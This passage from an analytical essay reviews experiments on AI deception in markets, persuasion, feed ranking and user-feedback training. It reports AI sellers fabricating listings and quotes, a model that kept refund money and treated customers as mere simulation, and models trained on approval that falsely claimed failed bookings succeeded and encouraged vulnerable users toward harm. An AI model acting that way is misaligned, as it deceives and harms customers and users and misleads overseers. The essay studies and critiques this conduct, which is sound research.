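Ying and colleagues credit these gains to more skilful lying, but their counts of false claims barely changed. In the condition where Qwen gained most, it made 3.88 false claims per session before the revision and 3.82 after it. GPT-5's win rate rose from 8% to 46% while the share of its sessions containing a falsehood fell from 98% to 96%. The share of Qwen's turns containing a falsehood did rise, from 70% to 82%. The models may have learned to lie more convincingly, or just to write better bids. Resubmitting the revised bids without the false claims would have shown which, and how much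 less often an honest bidder wins.

The paper calls deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", a term from biology. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, a newcomer who does something else fares worse. Let *E*(*X*, *Y*) be the payoff to a bidder who plays *X* against one who plays *Y*, with *D* for deception and *H* for honesty. Deception is stable if

*E*(*D*, *D*) > *E*(*H*, *D*),

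or if those two payoffs are equal and *E*(*D*, *H*) > *E*(*H*, *H*). Testing this would take a population of deceivers, an honest newcomer and enough rounds for the more successful strategy to spread. The experiment had one revision per model and a client that never learned it had been cheated. The researchers stopped after one step to avoid the confounding effects of long-term drift, but a claim about stability is a claim about the long term.

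The experiment also had no fully honest competitor. When the researchers steered the revision towards honesty, Gemini won every contract, but Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for models that revised without guidance. The paper describes the higher number as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, although it defines the measure as a count of distinct deceptive claims. Its evidence that deception transfers better to new tasks is also weak. Qwen won all nine unfamiliar scenarios after revising towards deception and the equivalent of six after revising towards honesty.

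Dishonesty did not help untrained models in *Used Car Salesbots?*, in which one AI buyer and one AI seller haggled over groceries. In one exchange, a seller that could have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. A judge scored honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness, with 1 for misleading but technically true statements. Agents that knew both sides' price limits had average honesty scores between 1.01 and 1.26 across five models. Yet in every model, the side that didn't know the other's limit got more of the gain from trade, largely because it opened with tougher offers.

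Training for profit lowered the most aggressive trained seller's honesty by 0.72 points and pushed the average price above what the goods were worth to the buyer. When the researchers blocked messages and left only the offers, trained buyers lost nearly all of their price advantage, while trained sellers kept their higher prices but closed 2.5% of deals instead of 63%.

### Whether rivals make it worse

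Neither experiment varied how much competition a seller faced. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) came closer, with a simulated marketplace built from real catalogues covering 3,350 brands and about 794,000 products. An AI merchant sees its rivals' listings and some of its own product's true attributes, then writes a listing. The fabrication rate is the share of the attributes the merchant adds that the full catalogue record doesn't support, so a correct guess about a hidden attribute doesn't count as fabrication.

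The researchers could vary how many products were sold by more than one merchant. Fabrication was negligible when a merchant's product was distinctive and rose sharply when rivals sold similar products. Of these results, this is the most direct evidence that competition itself increases lying. But the paper describes the pattern without giving rates for each level of overlap. Overlap also changes two things at once, because rivals' listings give a merchant both a reason to embellish and a list of attributes to copy.

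Yang and colleagues also varied the pressure in the prompt. In the baseline prompt, they asked the merchant to win more sales against direct competitors and did not mention honesty. In the other versions, they told it to include only attributes the product actually had. In a "win" version, they added that its only objective was to beat its competitors on attractiveness. In a "rival" version, they added that it would lose the sale if it left out any attribute a top competitor listed. With this added pressure, fabrication rates were 63% to 80% despite the honesty instruction.

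These prompts don't isolate rivalry, because even the baseline mentions competitors. The rival prompt also ends with "Ignore generic disclaimers", which a model could easily take as permission to disregard the honesty instruction. Without the honesty instruction, the rival prompt produced less fabrication (65% to 88%, depending on the model) than the win prompt (82% to 99%). Describing what particular competitors offer therefore doesn't seem to increase fabrication beyond the effect of telling a merchant that only winning matters.

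In another simulated market, competition brought down prices but not fraud. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) studied credence services, such as repairs, where the customer can't tell what she needed. Four experts competed for four customers, and GPT-5.1 played all of them. Each customer was equally likely to have a big problem or a small one. A cheap treatment cost the expert $2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost $6 and fixed both. A fix was worth $10 to the customer. An expert could therefore charge for the expensive treatment but give the cheap one, leaving a big problem unsolved.

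Experts nearly always planned to maximise their own payoff, whether their prompt told them to or gave them no objective. In a single round without rules, customers stayed away. Over 16 rounds, the experts competed by cutting prices because customers rewarded low prices. When the experts were self-interested, almost every customer was buying from the fourth round onward, yet fraud continued at close to its original level.

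Letting the AI customers see which treatment they had received brought little benefit. In theory, it could have allowed competition to end the fraud. An expert who charges $3 for the cheap treatment and $7 for the expensive one earns $1 either way, so he has no reason to choose the wrong one. Customers should choose him, and his rivals should have to match his prices. But the AI customers looked only at how high the prices were and ignored the experts' margins.

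Rivals can also discourage lies by exposing them, but they did little of this in the bidding experiment. Ying and colleagues ran a version in which two models could challenge each other's claims over several turns, and 80% to 92% of sessions still contained a falsehood. The challenger couldn't see its opponent's profile, so it could catch only contradictions, whereas a real competitor in the same trade would know more.

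Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a longer-running test of the same name from the start-up Andon Labs. A model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, dealing with difficult suppliers and refund demands, and is scored on the money it has at the end. In the Arena version, several models trade at the same location. TechFeed reported that in a July 2026 round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

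Opus 5 was the least scrupulous of the three. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs. It also joined schemes to coordinate prices and then broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Breaking a truce deceives a rival, but customers may benefit if the truce was keeping prices up.

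Some of this conduct also occurs without a competitor. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that in the single-player test, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund for an expired Snickers bar and then kept the money because "every dollar matters".

AI sellers can also win without misconduct. In another Arena contest, GPT-5.5 refunded its customers, quoted real prices to suppliers and still earned more than Claude Opus 4.7, which did neither. By contrast, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the earlier models' deception in Opus 4.8, but the model also performed worse than they had. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of honesty on performance, because the models also differ in business skill.

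### Asking sellers to be honest

Yang and colleagues tried six phrasings of the honesty instruction in the marketplace experiment, including a polite request, a strict ban, an appeal to the merchant's integrity and a checklist for verifying each attribute. Fabrication remained common with all six, ranging from 43% to 93% under the win prompt and from 52% to 83% under the rival prompt.

The only wording that helped much warned that false attributes would bring the merchant complaints, a lower reputation and a penalty. Under the win prompt, this warning reduced fabrication to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but fabrication stayed at 81% for Gemma 3 and 72% for Llama 3.3.

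A sentence in a prompt can make a seller honest, however, if it replaces the goal of winning rather than adding a goal that conflicts with it. Erlei and Meub told some experts that they cared only about fairness between themselves and the customer, and told others that their only objective was the combined payoff of both. Deliberate under-treatment nearly disappeared. The experts told to care about fairness sometimes gave the expensive treatment for a small problem, which wastes money but solves the problem.

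A profit-seeking deployer has little reason to choose the combined-payoff objective. Over 16 rounds without rules, the four experts with that objective lost about $60 between them, while their customers gained about $405. Where customers could see which treatment they had received, experts with the fairness objective earned more than experts with any other. But all four experts in a market shared the same objective, so the experiment doesn't show how one fair expert would do against three that cheat. That comparison would test whether a deployer who abstains from deception falls behind competitors.

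### A penalty based on complaints

A platform seldom knows whether a product is really waterproof, so it can't punish false claims directly. It can count complaints, but some cheated buyers never complain and some satisfied ones complain by mistake. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty for this situation. Each seller has a reputation *r* between 0 and 1, which the platform displays as up to five stars. After each round the platform subtracts

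*P* = *c*(1 + *λr*) · max(0, *D* − *τ*).

Here *D* is the seller's complaint rate, *τ* is the complaint rate the platform forgives, *c* is the overall strength of the penalty, and *λ* determines how much harder the penalty falls on highly rated sellers. In the experiments, *τ* was about 0.075 and *λ* was about 3.6.

Suppose, for example, that *c* = 0.5. An honest seller with a 5% complaint rate loses no reputation, because the platform forgives rates up to 7.5%. If a four-star seller (*r* = 0.8) invents attributes and its complaint rate reaches 17.5%, that rate is 0.10 above the forgiven level. Since 1 + *λr* is 3.88, the penalty is 0.5 × 3.88 × 0.10 = 0.194, or about one star. A one-star seller (*r* = 0.2) with the same complaint rate loses 0.086, or less than half a star. Reputation also recovers a little each round.

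The same complaints bring a larger penalty for a better-rated seller. The reasoning is that buyers scrutinise a trusted seller's claims less, so each complaint against it indicates more deception. Setting *λ* to 3.6 amounts to assuming that a cheated buyer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with no reputation as about one with a perfect reputation. That ratio comes from the researchers' model of buyers, so a real platform would have to measure its own.

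The forgiven margin protected honest sellers, who kept all their sales, compared with 91% under a strong flat penalty and 89% under the same formula with *τ* removed. Buyers also benefited, because sellers with poor ratings sold less. But the penalty on its own barely changed how much the merchants fabricated, even as their sales fell.

Fabrication dropped only when the researchers added a note to a merchant's prompt after its reputation had fallen. The note said that the merchant's latest change was hurting its reputation and sales and that it should reverse the change. When the note stayed in the prompt for the remaining rounds, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. Explaining in every prompt how false claims lead to lost sales had much less effect. Merchants often wrote that they should correct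 themselves, but their fabrication rate stayed near 50%.

Yang and colleagues call the result self-interested honesty, since the note never mentions honesty. They gave some merchants a placebo note of the same length, which had almost no effect, so asking merchants to reflect isn't enough. But the effective note is an instruction to undo a particular change. When the researchers showed a version of it in every round, merchants became honest even where lying didn't hurt their reputation, so the wording alone can produce at least some of the effect.

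A firm that fine-tunes a model on a measure that includes complaints and later sales might not need a note, but none of these experiments tested that.

A seller that understood the formula could also limit its lies to stay within the forgiven margin. The researchers calculated that the best such strategy would mislead about 2% of buyers, or 12.5% if one satisfied buyer in five complained by mistake. When they told AI merchants to try it, the merchants misled too many buyers and lost their ratings.

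Reputation was even less reliable when it depended on customers leaving. Erlei and Meub let customers in some markets recognise individual experts from one round to the next. When the experts had no stated objective, this raised the market's total income over 16 rounds from $234 to $322. When the experts were self-interested, it lowered total income, and the four customers together earned $55, compared with the roughly $102 they would have had if they had never bought. Klein and Leffler's theory of reputation requires cheated customers to leave, but these customers kept returning to experts who had cheated them if the price was low.

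Liability, which required experts to solve the customer's problem, worked better. In a one-round market with this rule, every customer took part. Experts who weren't instructed to care about others still charged for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one. This moved money from customers to experts, but the experts still solved every problem.

### Staking money on a claim

With a warrant, the seller stakes money on a claim before the sale, so the penalty for lying is already in place. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested warrants in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, with ten AI sellers and ten AI buyers, all played by GPT-4o, over ten rounds. A good product costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to the buyer, while a poor one costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. Sellers may advertise a poor product as good, and buyers discover the truth only after paying.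 To warrant a product advertised as good, the seller stakes $8. A buyer can challenge the warrant for $1 and collects the stake if the claim was false.

| What the seller does | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a good product as good | $4 | $4 |
| Sells a poor product as poor | $1 | $1 |
| Sells a poor product as good | $6 | −$4 |
| Sells a poor product as good with a warrant, and the buyer challenges | −$2 | $3 |

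Suppose that buyers challenge a share *p* of false warranted claims. The seller's average profit from such a claim is then 6 − 8*p*. Lying stops paying when this is less than the $4 from an honest sale:

6 − 8*p* < 4, so *p* > 1/4.

Buyers therefore need to challenge more than one lie in four. A challenge costs $1 and returns $8 if it succeeds, so a buyer gains on average by challenging whenever the chance of a lie is above one in eight.

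The one-in-four threshold comes from comparing one lie with one honest sale, but a seller who lies can also produce more. A seller has $18 a round for production, enough for four good products or nine poor ones. Four honest sales earn $16, while nine warranted lies earn 54 − 72*p*. Buyers must therefore challenge about 53% of lies before honesty earns more over a full round.

When only buyers' ratings restrained them, sellers made an average of 45.8 counterfeit sales (poor products sold as good) per run. When warrants were also available, the average was 14.0. Sellers' total profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625, and buyers' total gain rose from $776 to $1,485. Sellers offered 365 good products instead of 216, and those extra sales account for about $594 of the buyers' additional $709. The fall in counterfeits accounts for about $127.

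The actual payoffs don't explain why lying fell. Warrants were optional, and buyers had so much money that every product sold, with or without one. As Lei and colleagues note, a calculating seller would have skipped the warrant, lied, and kept the full $6. In the market with only ratings, the most profitable policy was to lie about everything, yet only about 13% of sales were counterfeit. Sellers were told in their instructions that buyers might not buy every product and that a warrant signals confidence, so they may have expected products without warrants to sell badly, as such products probably would in a real market.

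Counterfeiting also varied widely for reasons unrelated to warrants. In another set of runs with only ratings, sellers listed an average of 132 counterfeits per run. When sellers could talk to one another and had received bad economic news, the average was between 7.4 and 9.8, lower than the 14.0 in the market with warrants and no bad news.

When the news was a price war, in which competitors had supposedly cut their prices by 18% to 25%, warrants hardly reduced counterfeit sales, from 9.8 to 8.0. They cut these sales from 7.4 to zero when the news was a rise in platform fees, and from 9.6 to 1.0 when it was a loan payment that was due. Lei and colleagues infer that warrants are weakest when pressure reduces profit margins. That would fit Shleifer's account of thin margins, but no seller's margin shrank, because the platform set all prices and kept them fixed. With five runs per condition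 and large differences between runs, the contrast could easily be due to chance.

Every product sold at a fixed price, so no seller could take business from another. The experiment therefore tests the effect of penalties and provides little evidence about competition.

Warrants also showed benefits in studies involving people. Lei and colleagues adapted their design from a 2025 experiment by Mehta and colleagues, in which AI sellers faced human buyers. Those sellers also advertised deceptively when only reputation restrained them. Warrants reduced the deception and raised honest sellers' profits. In a study by Nichols and colleagues, people shared more true information and less false information when they could attach a warrant to it. Parker and colleagues applied the same idea to audited advertising auctions. Using data from X, they estimated benefits of several million dollars a month,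 a figure that Lei and colleagues describe as illustrative.

A stake has an advantage over a reputation, which a seller may be able to discard. In the market with only ratings, sellers wiped their records and started again about 11 times per run. A seller that has already put up $8 can't escape the penalty by changing its name. The stake also makes it possible to collect the penalty from sellers that otherwise couldn't pay it.

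But a warrant does little to deter lying unless someone can establish the truth. The simulated buyers learned a product's real quality with certainty after paying, but a buyer of a "clinically tested" cream never does, so *p* stays near zero and a warranted lie still earns close to $6. An independent laboratory could settle some of these claims, though testing costs money. Someone would have to rule on whether campaign claims are true, which raises the same fears of abuse as a fine for lying.

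### From simulated sellers to real ones

A simulated AI seller is more realistic than a simulated shopper, because a shop could deploy the same model with the same prompt. These experiments are therefore good evidence that ordinary models often invent claims when a prompt tells them to win, and that adding a request for honesty doesn't reliably stop them. They also show that payoffs matter, though less directly than a simple theory of incentives would predict. Merchants in the complaint experiment barely reacted to lost sales until a note pointed out the losses, and sellers in the warrant experiment reacted to a penalty they could have avoided.

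The buyers are the least realistic part of these experiments. Yang and colleagues showed four models two listings for the same product, one honest and one with invented features added. Three of the models chose the dishonest listing at least 95% of the time. The fourth chose it 80% of the time when it contained one invented feature, and more often when it contained several. These choices are reasonable because a product with more features is the better buy if the claims are true, and the models, like El and Zou's simulated customers, could not check them.

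Human and AI markets can also respond differently to the same rules. Erlei and Meub compared their results with an earlier experiment in which people played the same game. In the AI markets, more customers took part, prices were lower, and business was concentrated among fewer sellers. Fraud was also closer to all or nothing. The effects of reputation and visible treatment were less stable than they were with people, and often went in the opposite direction. A rule that fails in a simulation might therefore work among human customers, and vice versa.

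A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". It was willing to lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to get it to. It might treat real customers better, but a model that mistook them for simulated ones could treat them just as badly.

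Real sellers also have owners, who can read the listings, worry about lawsuits and replace a model that embarrasses them. Owners can write a prompt that is milder or worse than "Your ONLY objective is to beat competitors". Models also change quickly. Andon Labs found no deception in Opus 4.8 in May 2026, but by July its successor, Opus 5, was inventing quotes. A fabrication rate of 63% or 80% applies to one model with one prompt, and the next version could do much better or worse.

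## Experiments with human audiences

Premise 2 of the argument is that deception helps win an audience. Experiments with simulated shoppers can't show whether this is true of people, and the 38 people who compared El and Zou's sales pitches saw hardly any false claims. Larger experiments have measured what persuades people in political conversations, what holds their attention on social media and which chatbot replies they approve of.

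A winning message can contain falsehoods because they help it win, or because whatever makes it win also produces errors. Premise 5, that restraint loses ground, depends on the first explanation.

### Political conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. In it, 76,977 British participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Each person in the treatment group then talked with one of 19 language models, which the researchers had told to argue for the statement, and rated their agreement again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference between the treatment group's final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

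The researchers tried several ways to make the models more persuasive. Of the eight prompts they tested, an instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for "Be as persuasive as you can". The other prompts included storytelling and moral appeals. Another method used a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The researchers also fine-tuned some models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, much as El and Zou trained their models on winning pitches.

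A language model with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Using OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
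| Adding the reward model to downloadable models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Prompting for facts and evidence | +2.29 on average | −10 to −16 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 |
| Fine-tuning downloadable models on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.89 |
| Telling a model to make facts up | −0.73 (could be chance) | −2.51 |

The reward model's gain is large compared with the 7.3-point starting effect that Hackenburg and colleagues report for the downloadable models. The reward model made an 8-billion-parameter model, small enough for a modest campaign to run, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

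Fine-tuning is the exception in the table, since it improved accuracy without improving persuasion. So training on successful messages doesn't always make a model less truthful. The accuracy gain may have come from the small models copying conversations by larger, better-informed ones.

### What the false claims contributed

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models persuaded mainly by making many claims. Across prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. When prompted for facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, 62% of them accurate. With other prompts, it made fewer than 10, 78% of them accurate. The facts prompt therefore exposed people to roughly twice as many accurate claims and four times as many inaccurate ones.

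This pattern suggests that inaccuracy is mostly a side effect of making many claims. A model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes may run out of accurate ones and start guessing. After the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that a larger number of inaccurate claims made a model more persuasive. Telling a model to fabricate didn't make it more persuasive either, but that test was weak. The instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which is half a claim in a conversation with 20 claims.

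These figures give a rough estimate of how much persuasive effect a campaign would lose by removing inaccurate claims. A model combining all the most persuasive settings would shift opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, against 9.4 for the average condition. It would make 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or six or seven, would be inaccurate. If each claim really adds 0.30 points, deleting the inaccurate ones without replacing them would reduce the shift by about 2 points, and the model would keep more than two-thirds of its advantage over the average condition. The 0.30 is a correlation, so the true loss could be larger or smaller, but this is evidence against premise 5 in the kind of contest where the premise looked most plausible.

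Experiments during election campaigns also found that factual arguments persuade voters. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland, and for a ballot measure on psychedelics in Massachusetts. Of the 27 rhetorical strategies they analysed, supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. In all three countries the models made more inaccurate claims when arguing for candidates on the right, "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful" (commentary quoted in Nature Asia, 2025).

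*Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on both studies, reports that a model became much less persuasive when researchers told it to avoid factual claims. This shows that factual claims help a model persuade people, but not that false ones do. In a reaction for Science Media Centre Spain, an expert points out that neither paper says inaccurate information is more persuasive, although coverage of them could easily leave that impression.

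A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared accurate and inaccurate claims directly. It set AI systems against people who included world-champion debaters, and the AI systems beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

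In these conversations, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Listeners also couldn't tell them apart, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05, where 1 would be perfect) with listeners' sense that it had "lied or made things up". These results are enough to support a weak version of premise 2, because a message padded with false claims can persuade more than a shorter honest one.

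### Arguing for something false

Most political positions have some true facts in their favour, so a persuader can do well without lying. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied conspiracy theories, which are nearly always false. Each of their 3,996 American participants named one they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it.

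Standard GPT-4o, when allowed to lie, was on average about as persuasive arguing for a conspiracy theory as against it. Belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued for the conspiracy and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. However, arguing against the conspiracy more often produced very large changes of mind.

In the next experiment, the researchers told both sides to use only accurate arguments. Explicitly false claims for the conspiracies fell from 22.8% of the total to 5.9%, and the rise in belief shrank from 11.9 points to 4.6. Arguments against the conspiracies remained almost as persuasive as before, reducing belief by 11.0 points.

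In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to argue for a conspiracy, it didn't make the case at all, and it often ended up arguing against it as it went through the facts. In the rest, it had 64% of its former effect, and losing the false claims seems to explain the drop. Each experiment recruited its own participants, so this comparison is less secure than one within a single experiment. But the instruction changed the share of false claims by 17 percentage points, compared with 2.5 in the fabrication test, and the result is the best evidence here that falsehoods themselves persuade people.

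How much a deployer loses by being honest thus depends on what it is selling. A campaign loses little by sticking to the truth if its case is sound, but a lot if its case is bad. Competition between campaigns could reward honesty if the honest side also has the better case, but that isn't guaranteed.

The instruction to be accurate worked much better here than honesty instructions did in simulated markets, where AI merchants did not follow them. GPT-4o can probably identify which claims about the moon landing are false, but an AI merchant given only half of a product's record has to guess the rest.

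Screening individual claims for accuracy would still miss much of the deception. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the unconstrained models still raised belief in conspiracies by 10.7 and 11.5 points. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. For example, a speaker can list real oddities about an event and leave out the ordinary explanations.

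Developers can also prevent their models from promoting conspiracies. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused to do so and left participants believing them 14 points less than before. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied. Claude raised belief the most, by 23.2 points, while Gemini raised it by 16.1 points even though 89% of its claims were false, compared with 41% of Claude's. The models differ in many other ways, but a higher share of false claims evidently didn't guarantee more persuasion.

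### When people can check, and when they speak in public

People punish an AI for being wrong if they find out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had participants answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI. In the first four conversations, some AIs always argued for the right answer and others always argued for the wrong one. The fifth conversation tested how much participants still relied on the AI.

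When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, participants learned to rely on the helpful AI 67% of the time and the unhelpful one only 21%. Without that feedback, the unhelpful AI persuaded them 48% of the time, no less often than the helpful one (38%). Participants didn't lose trust in the unhelpful AI after four wrong answers in a row, because they didn't know the answers were wrong.

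Klein and Leffler's model of reputation depends on the same feedback, which voters rarely get. Being correct independently helped the AI only when it was arguing with people who were already confident in their answers.

Corrections can supply the missing feedback. In the conspiracy experiments, participants whom one AI had misled then talked to a second AI that rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, their belief in the conspiracy fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before they talked to either AI. But the researchers corrected everyone who had heard the false claims, and did so immediately, which no campaign can do.

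Honest persuasion also had much more effect than dishonest persuasion on what participants said they would post publicly. Costello and colleagues asked them to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. After an AI argued against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When the AI argued for the theory, the share who would post in its favour rose by under 9 points for the three models that complied. People may hesitate to risk their reputation on a claim they half believe. An influencer who needs followers to repost a falsehood therefore faces a harder task than one who only needs them to believe it, though the posts in this study were hypothetical.

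### How long persuasion lasts and how often it happens

The effects of persuasion fade. A September 2026 follow-up with participants in the debating experiments, 5 to 10 months after most of the conversations, found that the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 and that the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Shorter follow-ups found that more of the effect remained. In the 2025 *Science* study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports that about a third remained in the election experiments. A candidate needs the effect to last only until polling day, so fading protects voters less when the persuasion happens shortly before an election.

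A larger limit is that few people choose to spend nine minutes arguing with a political chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose assistant to use in daily life. For some, the assistant quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used an ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

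Velez and colleagues report the results in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions differ. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no proposal, those shifts are about 1 and 21 percentage points. Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap, because a passing remark is also much less persuasive than a sustained argument. About 60% of the hidden-persuasion group ever saw basic income mentioned, so even if the whole effect came from them, it averages under 0.06 for each person reached.

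*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot with ordinary campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds in an experiment with 5,267 people, and found no consistent evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive. Neither this experiment nor the one on hidden persuasion measured truthfulness, but they suggest that the gain from tuning a model is smaller outside paid conversations than in them.

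### Ranking posts by engagement

On social media, software selects the winners. An engagement-based ranker predicts how likely a user is to react to each post in various ways, such as liking it, replying or lingering over it. A typical system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. A calm post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.20. An infuriating post with a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply scores 0.54, so it ranks higher in the feed. The formula counts an angry reply as a sign that the user wanted to see the post.

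In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether users of Twitter, now X, wanted such posts. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets the ranker chose for each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. Users rated both sets without knowing which was which. Because the second set reflected whom each user had chosen to follow, the comparison isolates the ranker's effect.

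Compared with the chronological feed, the ranker's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Users said they wanted to see the ranker's choices slightly more overall (0.06), but its political tweets less (−0.18). Twitter's own tests had shown that the ranker kept people on the site for longer, so a platform that competes for time has a reason to show people political posts they say they don't want.

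The audit shows that optimising for attention favours hostility, but not whether it favours falsehood, because Milli and colleagues didn't measure whether the tweets were true. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced hostility, but mainly by removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

Research on young adults' news feeds is more relevant to accuracy. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), participants said they preferred high-quality sources, but their engagement showed no such preference. The feeds they put together for themselves were less similar to the engagement-ranked feed than random feeds were. An influencer who tunes a model on clicks would get no reward for the reliability these readers say they value. But low-quality sources are sometimes accurate, and the readers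 weren't choosing false stories over true ones.

Newer experiments suggest that platforms can offer something better without losing their audience. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) built each participant a feed from an interview about what they wanted to see. Participants preferred this feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29% of the time. The method of asking matters, since a feed based on settings that people filled in themselves did no better than the baseline.

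*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankers with 9,386 users during the 2024 American election season and reports that polarisation fell without a loss of engagement. If that holds for a whole platform, premise 5 fails for this kind of restraint, because a platform could adopt it and keep its users' attention. But the trials changed only the participants' feeds, while everyone else kept posting for the old ranker. A ranker applied to everyone would also change what people write.

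### Training on users' approval

Chatbots can learn from approval more directly, through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under their replies. The classic demonstration of the danger is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), by Williams, Carroll and colleagues. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B on ratings from simulated users, making highly rated conversations more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

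In one setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, the model acted as a therapist to users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When users rewarded encouragement, it learned to encourage them.

Most real users would presumably object to harmful encouragement, so the researchers had only 2% of the simulated users reward it. The model still learned to give it, but almost only to those users. Suppose, hypothetically, that good advice gets a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users and 30% of vulnerable ones, while harmful encouragement gets one from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of vulnerable ones. A model that can tell the two groups apart gets the most approval by giving good advice to ordinary users and harmful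 encouragement to vulnerable ones.

| What the model does | Average approval with 2% vulnerable users |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 79.0% |
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the vulnerable users | 80.2% |

Encouraging every user would badly hurt the model's ratings, but training can teach the model to behave differently depending on cues in what each user writes. In the experiment, the vulnerable users' background notes implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Training rewards harmful replies wherever those cues appear, and ratings from the other 98% of users don't discourage this because their conversations look different. A deployer watching average approval would see a slight improvement.

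The usual safeguards worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety training data helped little, even when it made up to three-quarters of the total. After another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success but began talking users out of travelling. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed the users' feedback to favor harmful replies. The experiment therefore assumes premise 2 and shows how thoroughly training exploits such feedback, which is evidence for premise 3. Training on user approval produced harmful replies even without a rival chatbot.

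*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports that a model trained to earn "love" reactions from real users began saying "bye!" for no reason. People tend to give that reaction at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. Goodbyes accompanied users' happiness without causing it, much as inaccurate claims accompanied persuasive arguments in the political studies.

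### Flattery

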